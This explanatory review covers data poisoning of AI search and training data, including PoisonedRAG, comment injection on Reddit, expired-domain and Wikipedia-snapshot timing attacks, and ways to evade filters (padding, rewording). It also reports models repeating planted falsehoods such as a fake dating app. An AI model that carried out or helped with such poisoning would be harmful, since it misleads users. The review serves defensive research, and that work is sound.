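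The sources, also invented, included newspapers, government agencies, social media accounts and private individuals. The team recorded the probability a model gave each answer when the tables had no sources, then added the sources and measured the change. For example, a model might give the first answer a probability of 50 per cent without sources, and 65 per cent when that answer comes from a government agency and the other from a social media account. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Measuring the change separates the effect of the source from any tendency the model already had to choose a particular answer.

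All 13 models preferred a table with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media accounts last. Eleven of the models preferred both government and newspapers to both individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

These preferences are reasonable if you know nothing else about a source. But the models could not check the labels, and an attacker can buy followers or write "according to the ministry" on a planted page.

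Asking a model which source it finds more credible is a poor substitute for this test. The team asked each model directly about 15 kinds of comparison, 195 cases in all. In 38 of them, the model stated the opposite of the preference it had shown when choosing between tables.

The models should often have declined to choose, since nothing in the tables proved which answer was right. When the team added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely used it. The three OLMo-2 models gave it an average probability of 1.3 per cent or less. One Qwen model was much more cautious, giving it 59 per cent when the tables had no sources and 46 per cent when they did.

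### Repetition outweighs the source

The team then tested whether weak sources could beat a strong one by repeating a claim. A table from a government agency gave one answer, and a table from a social media account gave another. Showing the account's table twice shifted the models' preferences towards its answer by an average of 30.0 points. Adding a second account with an identical table shifted them by 33.9 points. In both cases, all 13 models favoured the social media claim. But when the team named both accounts above a single table, the shift was only 6.2 points and the models still favoured the government's answer.

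So adding a second copy of the text had a much larger effect than adding a second source. The second source should count for more, as it does in the weighted vote described earlier, where repeated text from the same source adds no weight and a second independent source adds its full weight.

The source still had some influence, since repetition had its strongest effect when neither table had a source. But in most cases a repeated table with no source beat a single table that had one. Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not by enough to restore the original ranking.

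This result is worrying for AI search because the same propaganda often appears on many sites. However, the repeated tables were identical, and a search tool could easily remove exact copies before the model reads them. Real pages that repeat a claim usually word it differently. The experiment doesn't show how much a paraphrased copy would shift a model's preference, or whether a model that reasons step by step before answering would make the same mistake.

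### Training a model to ignore copies

The same team tested a partial fix on Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study. They trained a copy of the model to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. They also added an instruction to consider how credible the sources were. The training examples used only newspapers and individuals as sources, and the tests used government agencies and social media accounts, so the model couldn't just repeat what it had learned about particular kinds of source.

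Before the repair, this model preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points. Showing the social media claim twice shifted the preference by 33.2 points, which put government about 30 points behind. After the repair, the preference was 9.1 points and the shift was 7.2, so government stayed about two points ahead despite the repetition.

When one table came from a government agency and the other had no source, the repair reduced the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points. But it also reduced the model's ordinary preference for the government table, from 29.6 to 21.5 points.

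The team doesn't know whether the method works for other kinds of conflict or in realistic search. The method also can't improve a model's judgement about which sources deserve trust, because it trains the model to match the original model's judgement.

### Short comments on Reddit

Preferring institutional sources helps only if an institution has covered the subject. No government agency publishes a list of the best places to eat near Austin, so an AI search tool may rely on what people write on Reddit.

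*Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?* ("How do you fool ChatGPT with a short phrase from Reddit?"; Antipov, 2026) describes experiments by Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov of Cornell University on deep research agents, which run many searches and combine the results into a report. Sites where users write the content, such as Reddit, Wikipedia and Quora, appeared in about half of the queries and supplied nearly a quarter of all links.

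The researchers downloaded real Reddit discussions and altered the text on its way to the agent, without posting anything on Reddit. In one test, a short advertisement in a discussion about food near Austin led the model to recommend the advertised restaurant. In another, a model recommended a dating app that didn't exist. The researchers found that models often rely on how closely a passage matches the question rather than on how reliable its source is, so one comment could affect the answers to a group of similar questions.

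The two examples in Antipov's article suggest that a model will use a comment when it has no better source, as in a data void. They don't support the article's claim that algorithms trust ordinary users' text more than reliable sources, because the article mentions no reliable source that contradicted the comments. The article also gives no success rate, and altering the text in transit bypassed Reddit's moderators, who might have deleted the comments.

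Moderators may struggle with this kind of attack, though, because a few words in an otherwise ordinary comment are harder to notice than a long advertisement. Reddit says it fights spam and coordinated campaigns, and that it may ask the owners of suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them. That check wouldn't stop a restaurant owner who writes the comment personally.

### PoisonedRAG

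Researchers usually test defences with an attack called PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues published at a security conference in 2025. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents it has fetched. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then adds a few passages to the collection the system searches. Each passage has one part that gets it retrieved for the question and another that supports the false answer.

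*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reports that five planted passages per question were enough for the attack to succeed more than 90 per cent of the time. One of the standard collections contains about 2.7 million passages, so the planted ones are a tiny share of it. But the model reads only the few passages that best match the question, often five, and all of them can be planted. Some later attacks need only one passage.

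The benchmark favours the attacker in some ways. The attacker knows the exact question in advance and can write directly to the collection, without having to get past a crawler or a search engine's spam filter. Tests also commonly count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, even if the output mentions it only to reject it. So a 90 per cent success rate on this benchmark doesn't mean that 90 per cent of such attacks would work against a commercial search tool.

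### Content filters

Some defences check the text of each page for signs of manipulation. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose one such filter, RAGuard, in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*. It retrieves more passages than the model needs, to improve the chance of including genuine ones. It then splits each passage in two and uses a language model to measure how predictable each half's wording is. Planted passages sometimes join a string of odd words to ordinary prose, which makes one half much less predictable than the other.

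RAGuard removes a passage if the difference between its halves is unusually large in either direction, if either half is unusually unpredictable, or if the passage is unusually similar to the question. It sets each of these four limits so that the most extreme 2.5 per cent of a random sample of passages from the collection falls outside it. The filter could therefore wrongly remove up to about 10 per cent of honest passages.

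Cheng and colleagues report that RAGuard detects poisoning effectively, including two attacks designed to evade it. They also offer a mathematical guarantee of accuracy, but the proof assumes that the chance of a retrieved passage being poisoned equals the share of poisoned passages in the whole collection. That assumption is doubtful because the PoisonedRAG attack works by filling every place in the search results with passages that can make up a negligible share of the collection.

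### An obvious cue in the tests

Kumar and Sahaym noticed that PoisonedRAG's published code puts the exact target question at the start of every planted passage. Honest passages in the test collections rarely contain the question word for word, so a check that looked only for the exact question caught every planted passage and wrongly removed 2.5 per cent of honest ones. A filter can therefore do very well on this test without detecting anything false or suspicious in the rest of the passage.

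Researchers deleted the question from the published passages, changed nothing else, and ran several defences on both versions. The search system still retrieved 93 per cent of the planted passages, compared with 99 per cent before. The share of planted passages that RAGuard failed to remove rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent.

| Defence | Planted passages missed, with the question | Planted passages missed, without it | Honest passages removed, with and without |
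|---|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 76.3% | 6.5%, 6.1% |
| TrustRAG (first stage) | 0% | 7.0% | 14.9%, 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 17.2% | 2.5%, 11.7% |
| Duplicate filter | 67.8% | 98.9% | 0.5%, 0.9% |
| Check for the exact question | 0% | 88.2% | 2.5%, 2.3% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender performed much better because they look for groups of similar passages. That similarity is another feature of the attack, which plants five passages making the same point. An attacker who plants only one passage wouldn't create such a group.

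TrustRAG's result is also less impressive than it looks. Kumar and Sahaym ran its published code on the top five passages for each question. In 86 of 100 cases, all five were planted. In 84 cases, TrustRAG removed all five and left the model with none. This is better than passing on five false passages, but it doesn't give the user any good evidence.

A medical collection used in other tests had a different flaw. Its planted passages were much shorter than the genuine ones, so a filter could catch them by length alone. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length by adding words from genuine passages in random order. TrustRAG's first stage caught every planted passage before the padding but missed 82.7 per cent of them after it.

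Padding the planted passages caused a filter that Kumar and Sahaym had trained themselves to miss 98.6 per cent of them, up from none. The filter still gave the planted passage a higher suspicion score in about 95 per cent of random pairs of one planted and one honest passage. But the padding had lowered the planted passages' scores enough that almost all fell below the cut-off for removal. A new cut-off that wrongly removed 5 per cent of honest passages would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1 per cent. A paper that reported only the 95 per cent figure would make the filter look excellent, even though it would catch almost no planted passages at its original cut-off.

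They also examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight definitely used poison that contained the target question, and five used poison with another giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated passage. Two used poison with neither kind of giveaway, and the publications didn't give enough information to classify the other six, including RAGuard's own evaluation. Twelve of the 21 didn't report how many honest passages the defence removed at the setting it would use in practice.

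This preprint is strong evidence that the usual tests overstate how well content filters work, but its exact numbers are less certain. The experiments used only 40 test questions per collection, and the collections held between 21,000 and 34,000 documents. RAGuard has no public code, so Kumar and Sahaym wrote their own version. Another of their reimplementations had a serious error in an earlier draft, which they corrected.

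A content filter, like the quality filters used in training, cannot detect fluently written falsehoods. It may also remove honest pages that match a question exactly, such as a company's FAQ page.

### Agreement checks

Comparing pages with one another can catch a well-written false claim that a content filter would miss. RobustRAG does this by having the model answer from each page separately and then combining the answers, so it works only if most of the pages are genuine.

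*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested the defence RobustRAG with five planted passages and ten candidates per question. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 33 per cent of one set of questions with RobustRAG and 30 per cent without it. With the weaker Llama-2-13B, RobustRAG reduced the success rate from 77 to 62 per cent.

GuardRAG treats close agreement between passages as a possible sign of poisoning. It fetches ten passages instead of five, removes near-identical ones, and groups the rest by similarity of meaning. Among groups of at least three passages, it then removes the group that scores highest on a combination of relevance, size and closeness. On the same questions, this reduced the attack's success rate to 8 per cent with GPT-4o and 6 per cent with Llama-2-13B.

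GuardRAG works because current attacks produce very similar passages. In 896 of 900 test cases, the planted passages were more similar to one another than to the honest ones. But an attacker can vary the wording. When Jiao and colleagues split the five planted passages into groups of three and two with different wording, GuardRAG still kept the attack's success to 6 per cent. When the attacker could test passages against GuardRAG and keep the ones that passed, success rose to 23 per cent. That is well below the 77 per cent without a defence, but only 64 per cent of the answers were correct.

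GuardRAG also offers little protection against attacks that use only one or two passages, since it never removes a group smaller than three. Two planted passages would have less influence among eight good ones, but an obscure subject may not have that many.

A more basic problem is that honest sources also agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages and no poison, GuardRAG removed 35.6 per cent of the honest passages, and accuracy fell from 90 to 72 per cent. Real search results often overlap like this, because newspapers rewrite the same agency report and reference sites repeat the same facts.

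If ten seemingly independent sites agree on a claim, truth discovery would count that as strong evidence that the claim is true, while GuardRAG would treat it as a possible attack. Either could be right, depending on whether the sites really are independent, which can't be determined from how similar their text is. Who owns the sites, when they published and which errors they share would be more useful evidence, but GuardRAG uses only the text.

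### Ranking by source

A search system can also use what it knows about the source. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a fixed weight for its type of source. Peer-reviewed papers get 0.95, government pages 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50, user posts 0.40, unknown sources 0.35 and AI-generated text 0.30. The researchers chose these weights by judgement, not from data.

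The researchers tested the method on ten health questions and 120 documents, including ten planted ones that contained false or misleading medical claims. The share of relevant documents in the top five results rose from 48 to 72 per cent. The share of planted documents fell only from 32 to 28 per cent (from 16 to 14 of the 50 places), and it rose for two of the ten questions. The researchers suggest that the new ranking can push down honest documents of low-rated types and let planted ones move above them.

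This is a poor result, given that every planted document was accurately labeled as a user post or AI-generated text. An attacker would choose a better label if the system allowed it, and the researchers found that falsely labeled documents were harder to suppress. But with so few questions, a difference of two places could easily be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that ranking by source can't work.

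The weights also put unknown sources at a disadvantage. A page from an unknown source with a similarity of 0.9 gets a final score of 0.315, so it ranks below a government page that barely addresses the question, which has a similarity of 0.4 and scores 0.36.

The system could in principle learn better weights from feedback. The researchers added a rule that raised the weight of a source type when its documents were relevant and lowered it when they were planted. They used the correct labels as feedback, which a real search tool wouldn't have. After ten questions, the weight for government sources had risen from 0.90 to 0.995, while the weights for blogs, user posts, AI-generated text and unknown sources hadn't changed. The researchers explain that documents of these types never reached the top five in this test, so the system received no feedback on them. A source type that starts with a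 low weight may therefore never get the feedback needed to raise it.

In their survey, Kumar and Sahaym found no defence that kept a trust score for each source and updated it through a defined feedback channel. To build one, developers would have to decide who judges whether an item is false, how they check it, and how their judgement changes the source's score. Part of the technology exists, as Tran and colleagues describe a "traceback" stage in which tools identify the documents responsible for a bad answer, but someone still has to notice that the answer is bad.

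### A simple reputation score

One common way to score a source is (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2), where "good" is the number of its items that reviewers have found accurate and "bad" is the number they have found false. The extra 1 and 2 keep the score from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single item. A source with no record scores 0.5. After 20 accurate items and no false ones, it scores 21/22, or about 0.955.

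If this source then publishes a falsehood and reviewers expose it, the score falls to 21/23, or 0.913. After four exposed falsehoods the score is 0.808, and a fifth lowers it to 0.778. A search tool that fully trusts sources scoring at least 0.8 will therefore still fully trust this one after four exposed falsehoods, though a scammer needs only one to plant a fake support number.

The score also weights every item equally. Twenty correct weather reports earn as much credit as twenty correct articles about medicine, so an attacker will build a record with whatever is easiest to get right. Separate scores for each subject would make this harder, but each score would be based on fewer items.

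Only exposed falsehoods count against a source, and users rarely report them. If reviewers exposed one falsehood in ten, a source with 20 accurate items could publish about 50 falsehoods before five were exposed. Counting every unchallenged item as accurate would make the problem worse. A site that published only falsehoods would then settle at a score of about 0.9, because nine out of ten of its items would be counted as accurate. The system should count only items that someone has checked.

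An attacker can also switch to a new domain when the old one loses trust. After ten exposed falsehoods, the source in the example scores 0.656 and needs 23 more accurate items to get back to 0.8, while a new domain starts at 0.5 and needs only three. After five exposed falsehoods, the old domain also needs three, so a new domain requires fewer accurate items only from the sixth falsehood onward.

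A lower starting score would make this trick less attractive. So would attaching the score to the person or company behind a site, but the open web has no reliable way to identify them. Kumar and Sahaym's design for a trust score assumes that an outside service has already confirmed each source's identity.

It's not always clear what should count as a source. If all of Reddit has one trust score, every new account benefits from the accuracy of the others. If each account has its own score, most will have too few checked posts to judge. Scammers who hack a university website also get the university's score.

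### When old evidence fades

A score can also give more weight to recent behaviour, so that a long good record doesn't protect a source forever. In Kumar and Sahaym's design, each new judgement reduces the influence of earlier ones, and evidence of poisoning fades more slowly than evidence of honesty. The system trusts a source less once the source's estimated rate of poisoning exceeds the rate expected across all documents.

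A system penalises a source that turns bad much faster when it expects little poisoning. In a simulation, an attacker first built up the best record the system allowed. Cancelling the benefit of that record took 19 exposed items when the system expected 34.3 per cent of documents to be poisoned, but only three when it expected 5 per cent.

The same strictness can hurt honest sources. If the system expects 5 per cent of items to be poisoned, a source loses its better-than-average rating once reviewers judge more than about 1.3 per cent of its items to be poisoned. This catches an attacker who mixes a little poison into accurate material, but it also penalises an honest site if reviewers wrongly condemn that share of its items. A rival or a propagandist could use false complaints to take away an honest site's rating, and would need to mislead reviewers about only two in a hundred items. With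 an expected rate of 34.3 per cent, the limit rises to about 11.5 per cent, which protects the honest site better but lets an attacker plant more poison before losing the rating.

These figures come from formulas and simulations. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments with documents, a document's source always revealed whether it was planted, so they rightly don't count the trust score's results as evidence that the score detects poison.

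### The cost to new and minority sources

Any system that demotes sources that have no track record will demote honest newcomers along with attackers' new domains. This matters most where established sources have written little. A resident's new website may be the only accurate account of a small town, and a patient group may describe a drug's side effect before any health agency does. Demoting these sources leaves only those that already have high scores, and there may be none on the subject.

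Reviewers who judge accuracy by what most established sources report may also penalize a source that is right to disagree with the majority. To them, the first newspaper to reveal a scandal will seem to have published a falsehood. Its score could fall just when its reporting is most valuable, and might recover only after others confirm the story and someone corrects the earlier judgement.

Trust can also depend on the subject. *Whose Facts Win?* cites a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda, although a general ranking would put newspapers above individuals. The researchers consider trust in institutions generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that people from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account.

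A system could reduce these problems by storing each site's score along with the number of items it has checked from that site. A site with no record and a site that was wrong on 50 of 100 items both score 0.5, but only the second is known to be unreliable. The search tool could label the first as untested, show it in some results and have reviewers check it early. It would have to give the same chance to every new domain an attacker registers, so the number of untested sites it could safely show would depend on how many the reviewers could check.

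## Can corrections keep pace with attacks?

Reviewers need time to check a site, and an attacker can keep publishing while they do. The risk to AI search depends on how many planted pages are live when someone asks a question. For training, a planted page only has to be live when the crawler visits, because the crawler's copy can remain after the page is taken down.

### Pages added and pages removed

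If an attacker adds pages at a steady rate and each is removed after the same delay, the number live at any moment is the number added per day times the delay in days. Ten pages a day with a 14-day delay gives 140 live pages. Cutting the delay to two days reduces that to 20, and the attacker would have to post 70 a day to get back to 140.

In a data void, the attacker may need only one live page. Cutting the correction delay from 14 days to two means the attacker has to replace that page every two days instead of every 14, which is seven times the work but still very little.

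The average delay can also leave out pages that nobody finds. Suppose attackers plant ten pages a day, and reviewers remove nine of them after one day but never notice the tenth. After a year, about nine pages awaiting removal are up, along with 365 that nobody noticed. Removing the nine twice as fast would make almost no difference. Since users rarely report plausible falsehoods, finding planted pages is probably a bigger problem than taking them down.

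Search companies can also make planted pages useless without removing them one by one. In an early form of manipulation called Googlebombing, many sites linked to a page using the same phrase so that it ranked first for that phrase. According to Fortune (2024), Google changed its algorithm in 2007 to prevent this. Such a change works on pages that reviewers have never seen, but only if the pages share a trick the algorithm can recognise.

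### The hot dog test

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, the BBC journalist who planted the hot dog story, published a post on his personal website called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs", which gave the results of an invented contest in South Dakota. He said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he had heard people were doing this all over the internet and wanted to see if it was really so easy. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* reports that the whole trick took about 20 minutes and that Google's data showed practically no searches for the subject.

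Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode were repeating his claims and citing the post, according to Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026) ("They trick Gemini and ChatGPT into giving false information"). Anthropic's chatbot treated the claims as a possible joke and didn't repeat the details. A chatbot can therefore recognize that a single personal website is weak evidence, even when nothing contradicts it. But this was only one silly claim, and a false refund policy wouldn't sound like a joke.

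Google and OpenAI conceded to the BBC that their tools can make mistakes. OpenAI said it works to detect and stop manipulation, and Google said its systems keep 99 per cent of results free of spam. If the other 1 per cent were spread evenly, about one search in ten would have spam among its first ten results. Spam won't be spread evenly, because attackers do best on subjects that few others cover, so the overall figure is a poor guide to how much spam appears in these data voids.

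On 15 May 2026, Google changed the wording of its spam policies (PPC Land, 2026). They now count "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" as spam. According to Search Engine Land, the old wording mentioned only attempts to rank content highly. In *Google’s AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*, Ticong (2026) presents the change as following a BBC investigation, but Google's stated reason in its changelog was to clarify that the policies cover all of Search.

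The false claim spread within a day, while Google's new wording took about three months to appear. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because, as PPC Land points out, the update applies existing rules, and Google could have acted against the post at any time. But Google still has to find planted pages before it can apply those rules, and the new wording gives no reason to expect a shorter delay.

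Asking the chatbots the same question again wouldn't tell us much either, because news stories in several languages have now filled the void by explaining that the contest never happened. A fair retest would need a new harmless falsehood on a subject nobody has written about. It should also record how many days the chatbots take to stop repeating the falsehood, which would give the model above a measured number.

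### Why quick removal helps less in training

Suppose an attacker plants ten pages a day, each page is removed after 14 days, and a crawler copies every live planted page once a month. The number of planted pages on the live web stays at 140, but the crawler's archive grows by 140 a month, or 1,680 in a year. If pages are removed after two days instead, the live total stays at 20 and the archive grows by 240 in a year. If 5.5 per cent of the archived pages pass the filters, the rate measured for Olmo 3's filters, a year of crawling adds about 92 planted pages to the training data with the 14-day delay and about 13 with the two-day delay.

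An attacker who knew when the crawler was coming could get many more pages through the same filters. If they posted the year's 3,650 pages just before its visits, about 200 would get through, even if somebody removed every page two days later.

Real crawlers miss many pages. DFRLab found that the Pravda network's English-language site was growing much faster than Common Crawl's copy of it. But once a page is in a published archive, it stays there. PPC Land reports that Common Crawl can't edit the archive files without breaking their integrity, so it filters the page's address out of later crawls and hides it from its public search tools. The page remains in any copies of the files that people already have.

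Attackers don't need their own websites, either, because they can post comments on other people's. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues detected comments on 3.4 per cent of 181,857 crawled pages, and 71.9 per cent of the comments they planted in saved copies survived conversion to plain text. After accounting for the filters as well, a comment aimed at a random page has a 0.13 per cent chance of ending up in training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 comments through, or about 6,300 if they skipped pages without comments.

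Those figures leave out moderation, because the researchers didn't post anything on real sites. A site that holds comments for approval can keep poisoned comments from appearing. WordPress runs 85.2 per cent of the pages with comments, so stricter default settings there could prevent more poisoning than thousands of moderators deleting comments afterwards.

Developers also have an advantage over search companies because they can wait months between a crawl and the start of training, and use that time to drop sites that somebody has exposed. A developer using a crawl from 2025, for instance, could have blocked the Pravda domains that investigators had already exposed. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing different crawls of the same page and treating new comments as riskier.

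### Expired domains

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied two ways attackers can exploit the timing of data collection. The first affects datasets such as LAION-400M, which list web addresses and captions for images, so each developer has to download the images separately. If a listed domain expires, anyone can buy it and serve a different image to everyone who downloads the dataset later.

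At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of the images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000, for a year. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and even on the day it was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000.

The researchers bought some expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent, in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify the targeted image 60 per cent of the time. They checked two datasets for signs of a real attack of this kind and found none.

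The researchers proposed defending datasets with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. The dataset's maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six datasets added hashes, and the researchers added an option to check them to the most popular download tool. Three datasets published after the first version of the paper still had no hashes.

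The check is so strict that it can reject most of the images still available in a dataset. The researchers compared an image dataset from 2018 with what was online in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still there, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. Sites routinely resize and re-encode images, so the check would have discarded 1.8 million images, nearly all of them presumably harmless.

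Most text for language models comes from archives that store copies of pages, so buying a domain later can't change the old copy. The buyer can still influence the next crawl and may inherit the site's standing in search results. An expired domain can therefore give an attacker a good record that someone else earned, rather than just the clean record of a new domain. Google (2024) made it a spam offence to repurpose an expired domain mainly to manipulate rankings, and gives the example of a former medical site.

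### Edits timed to Wikipedia's snapshots

The second attack described by Carlini and colleagues uses Wikipedia's periodic copies. Copying of the English edition began on the 1st and 20th of each month, took almost a day, and went through the articles in a predictable order, so the researchers could usually estimate to within about 30 minutes when an article would be copied. A false edit made shortly before then could be copied before an editor reverted it.

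In 18 months of edits up to June 2022, editors made about half of their reversions within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, but 32 per cent took more than an hour. The earlier estimate that an attacker could have got false edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles is based on these times and does not account for limits on editing or blocked accounts. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 per cent, mostly because smaller editions are quicker to copy and the timing of the copying is easier to predict.

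These times cover only the edits that Wikipedia's editors reverted, so a plausible false figure that nobody noticed isn't in the data. Editors probably revert obvious vandalism very quickly, but we can't infer that they catch 90 per cent of all false edits within a day.

The researchers proposed copying Wikipedia's articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5 per cent of them from a randomly timed edit. It would be better to copy the articles, wait a day, and then apply any corrections trusted editors have made. If editors catch 50 per cent of bad edits in five minutes and 90 per cent in a day, waiting cuts the share that gets through from 50 to 10 per cent. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability. Waiting works well for Wikipedia because editors already check its articles, but nobody does this for most of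 the web.

### Repairs after release

Blocking a domain is the quickest way to repair a poisoned system that is already in use. DFRLab recommends it for retrieval poisoning because the search tool can stop using the site immediately. Each block takes little effort, even if the attacker then moves to another domain.

Filtering the system's output works however the poison got in. It works better on fake support numbers, which a program can match exactly, than on false claims in prose, which the model can phrase in many ways. The falsehood also stays in the weights, so anyone who runs an open-weight model without the filter will still get it.

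Developers can also try to alter the weights directly, through approximate unlearning or model editing, which changes a small part of them to replace one stored association. Both methods require the developer to know what to remove, and the model may still repeat the claim when asked questions that nobody tested. With a backdoor, the developer may not know the trigger or what it does.

Retraining on the same crawl would put the poison back, so the developer first has to find it in the data. Repeating Olmo 3's larger run would cost about $1.6 million at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, and retraining a leading commercial model would presumably cost far more.

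Restarting from a copy of the model saved partway through training wouldn't help much if the poisoned documents are scattered through the data. With 250 of them placed at random, the first will appear on average after 0.4 per cent of the run, so the developer would have to redo almost all of it. A saved copy is much more useful if the poison came in late, such as in a bad batch of example answers.

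### Does only retraining remove poison?

DFRLab claims that once harmful content is in a model's weights, "the only fix is a full (and extremely expensive) retrain". It bases this on the 250-document result, which involved a backdoor that produces gibberish, not a planted belief.

A better test is the experiment in which Graf and colleagues planted preferences, such as for Boeing over Airbus, and then trained the models further on clean chat and safety conversations. The results for the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, were:

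| Share of training tokens poisoned | Increase in preference after pretraining | Increase left after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 11.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 0.01% | 18.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 0.1% | 19.0 points | 2.6 points |

Most of the effect disappeared without retraining or any attempt to correct the planted preference. Using a hundred times as much poison left the remaining effect almost unchanged. The test used only 20 comparisons for each pair of companies, so the remaining two or three points could be due to chance.

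The poison in the table looked like a conversation between a user and an assistant. When the researchers removed the labels, so that it read more like ordinary text, the effect of the highest dose went from an increase of 18.2 points to a slight decrease. This fits poorly with Hu and colleagues' suggestion that post-training is weakest against ordinary prose. But nothing in the clean data contradicted the rule that Hu and colleagues planted, which may be why the rule survived.

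DFRLab's claim is therefore too strong for belief poisoning, at least in small models. It's closer to true for backdoors, although clean training removed some of those too. Full retraining on cleaned data is the only repair here that would guarantee the poison is gone, but a developer who only needs the model to stop repeating a claim often doesn't need to retrain it fully. We still don't know whether the same holds for a propaganda story in a large commercial model, because a preference between two aircraft makers is much simpler to plant.

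### Cheaper text and better checking

AI has already made false text cheap. The 2,000 false medical articles described earlier cost $5, or a quarter of a cent each. The roughly 4,500 pages needed to get 250 past Olmo 3's filters would cost about $11. If a much better filter let through only 1 per cent, the attacker would need 25,000 pages, which would cost about $63. Domains, accounts and getting crawlers to visit probably cost more than the writing, so even cheaper text shouldn't help attackers much.

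For attackers, the variety of AI-written text may matter more than its price, because a language model can easily write thousands of different wordings that get past deduplication. Developers can't simply discard all AI-written pages either, because most probably have nothing to do with poisoning and they may make up a large share of the new web. *If You're Reading This, You're Probably an AI Bot* (Pearl, 2026) cites a report that AI wrote more than 35 per cent of new web pages.

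Cheaper AI helps defenders too, but they have more to read. If checking a page cost as much as writing one of those articles, checking the 3.15 billion web documents behind Olmo 3's training mix would cost about $8 million. Reading is usually cheaper than writing, and developers can use small classifiers for most of the checking. AI search favours the defender, since a strong model only has to examine the ten or so pages it has retrieved.

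Some developers already have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues tested how this affects poisoned text. Rewriting removed the poison signal from text meant to make a model produce gibberish or repeat its instructions, but about two thirds of the planted beliefs survived. A model rewriting a page is unlikely to remove a fluent false sentence unless it can detect that the sentence is false. So better AI processing may help mostly against strange-looking poison, which simpler filters might catch anyway.

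AI checking will probably benefit mostly large developers working in widely spoken languages. DFRLab expects smaller developers of open-weight models to rely more on public crawls and to filter them less carefully. In a language with little text online, a checking model also has fewer genuine pages to compare with planted ones.
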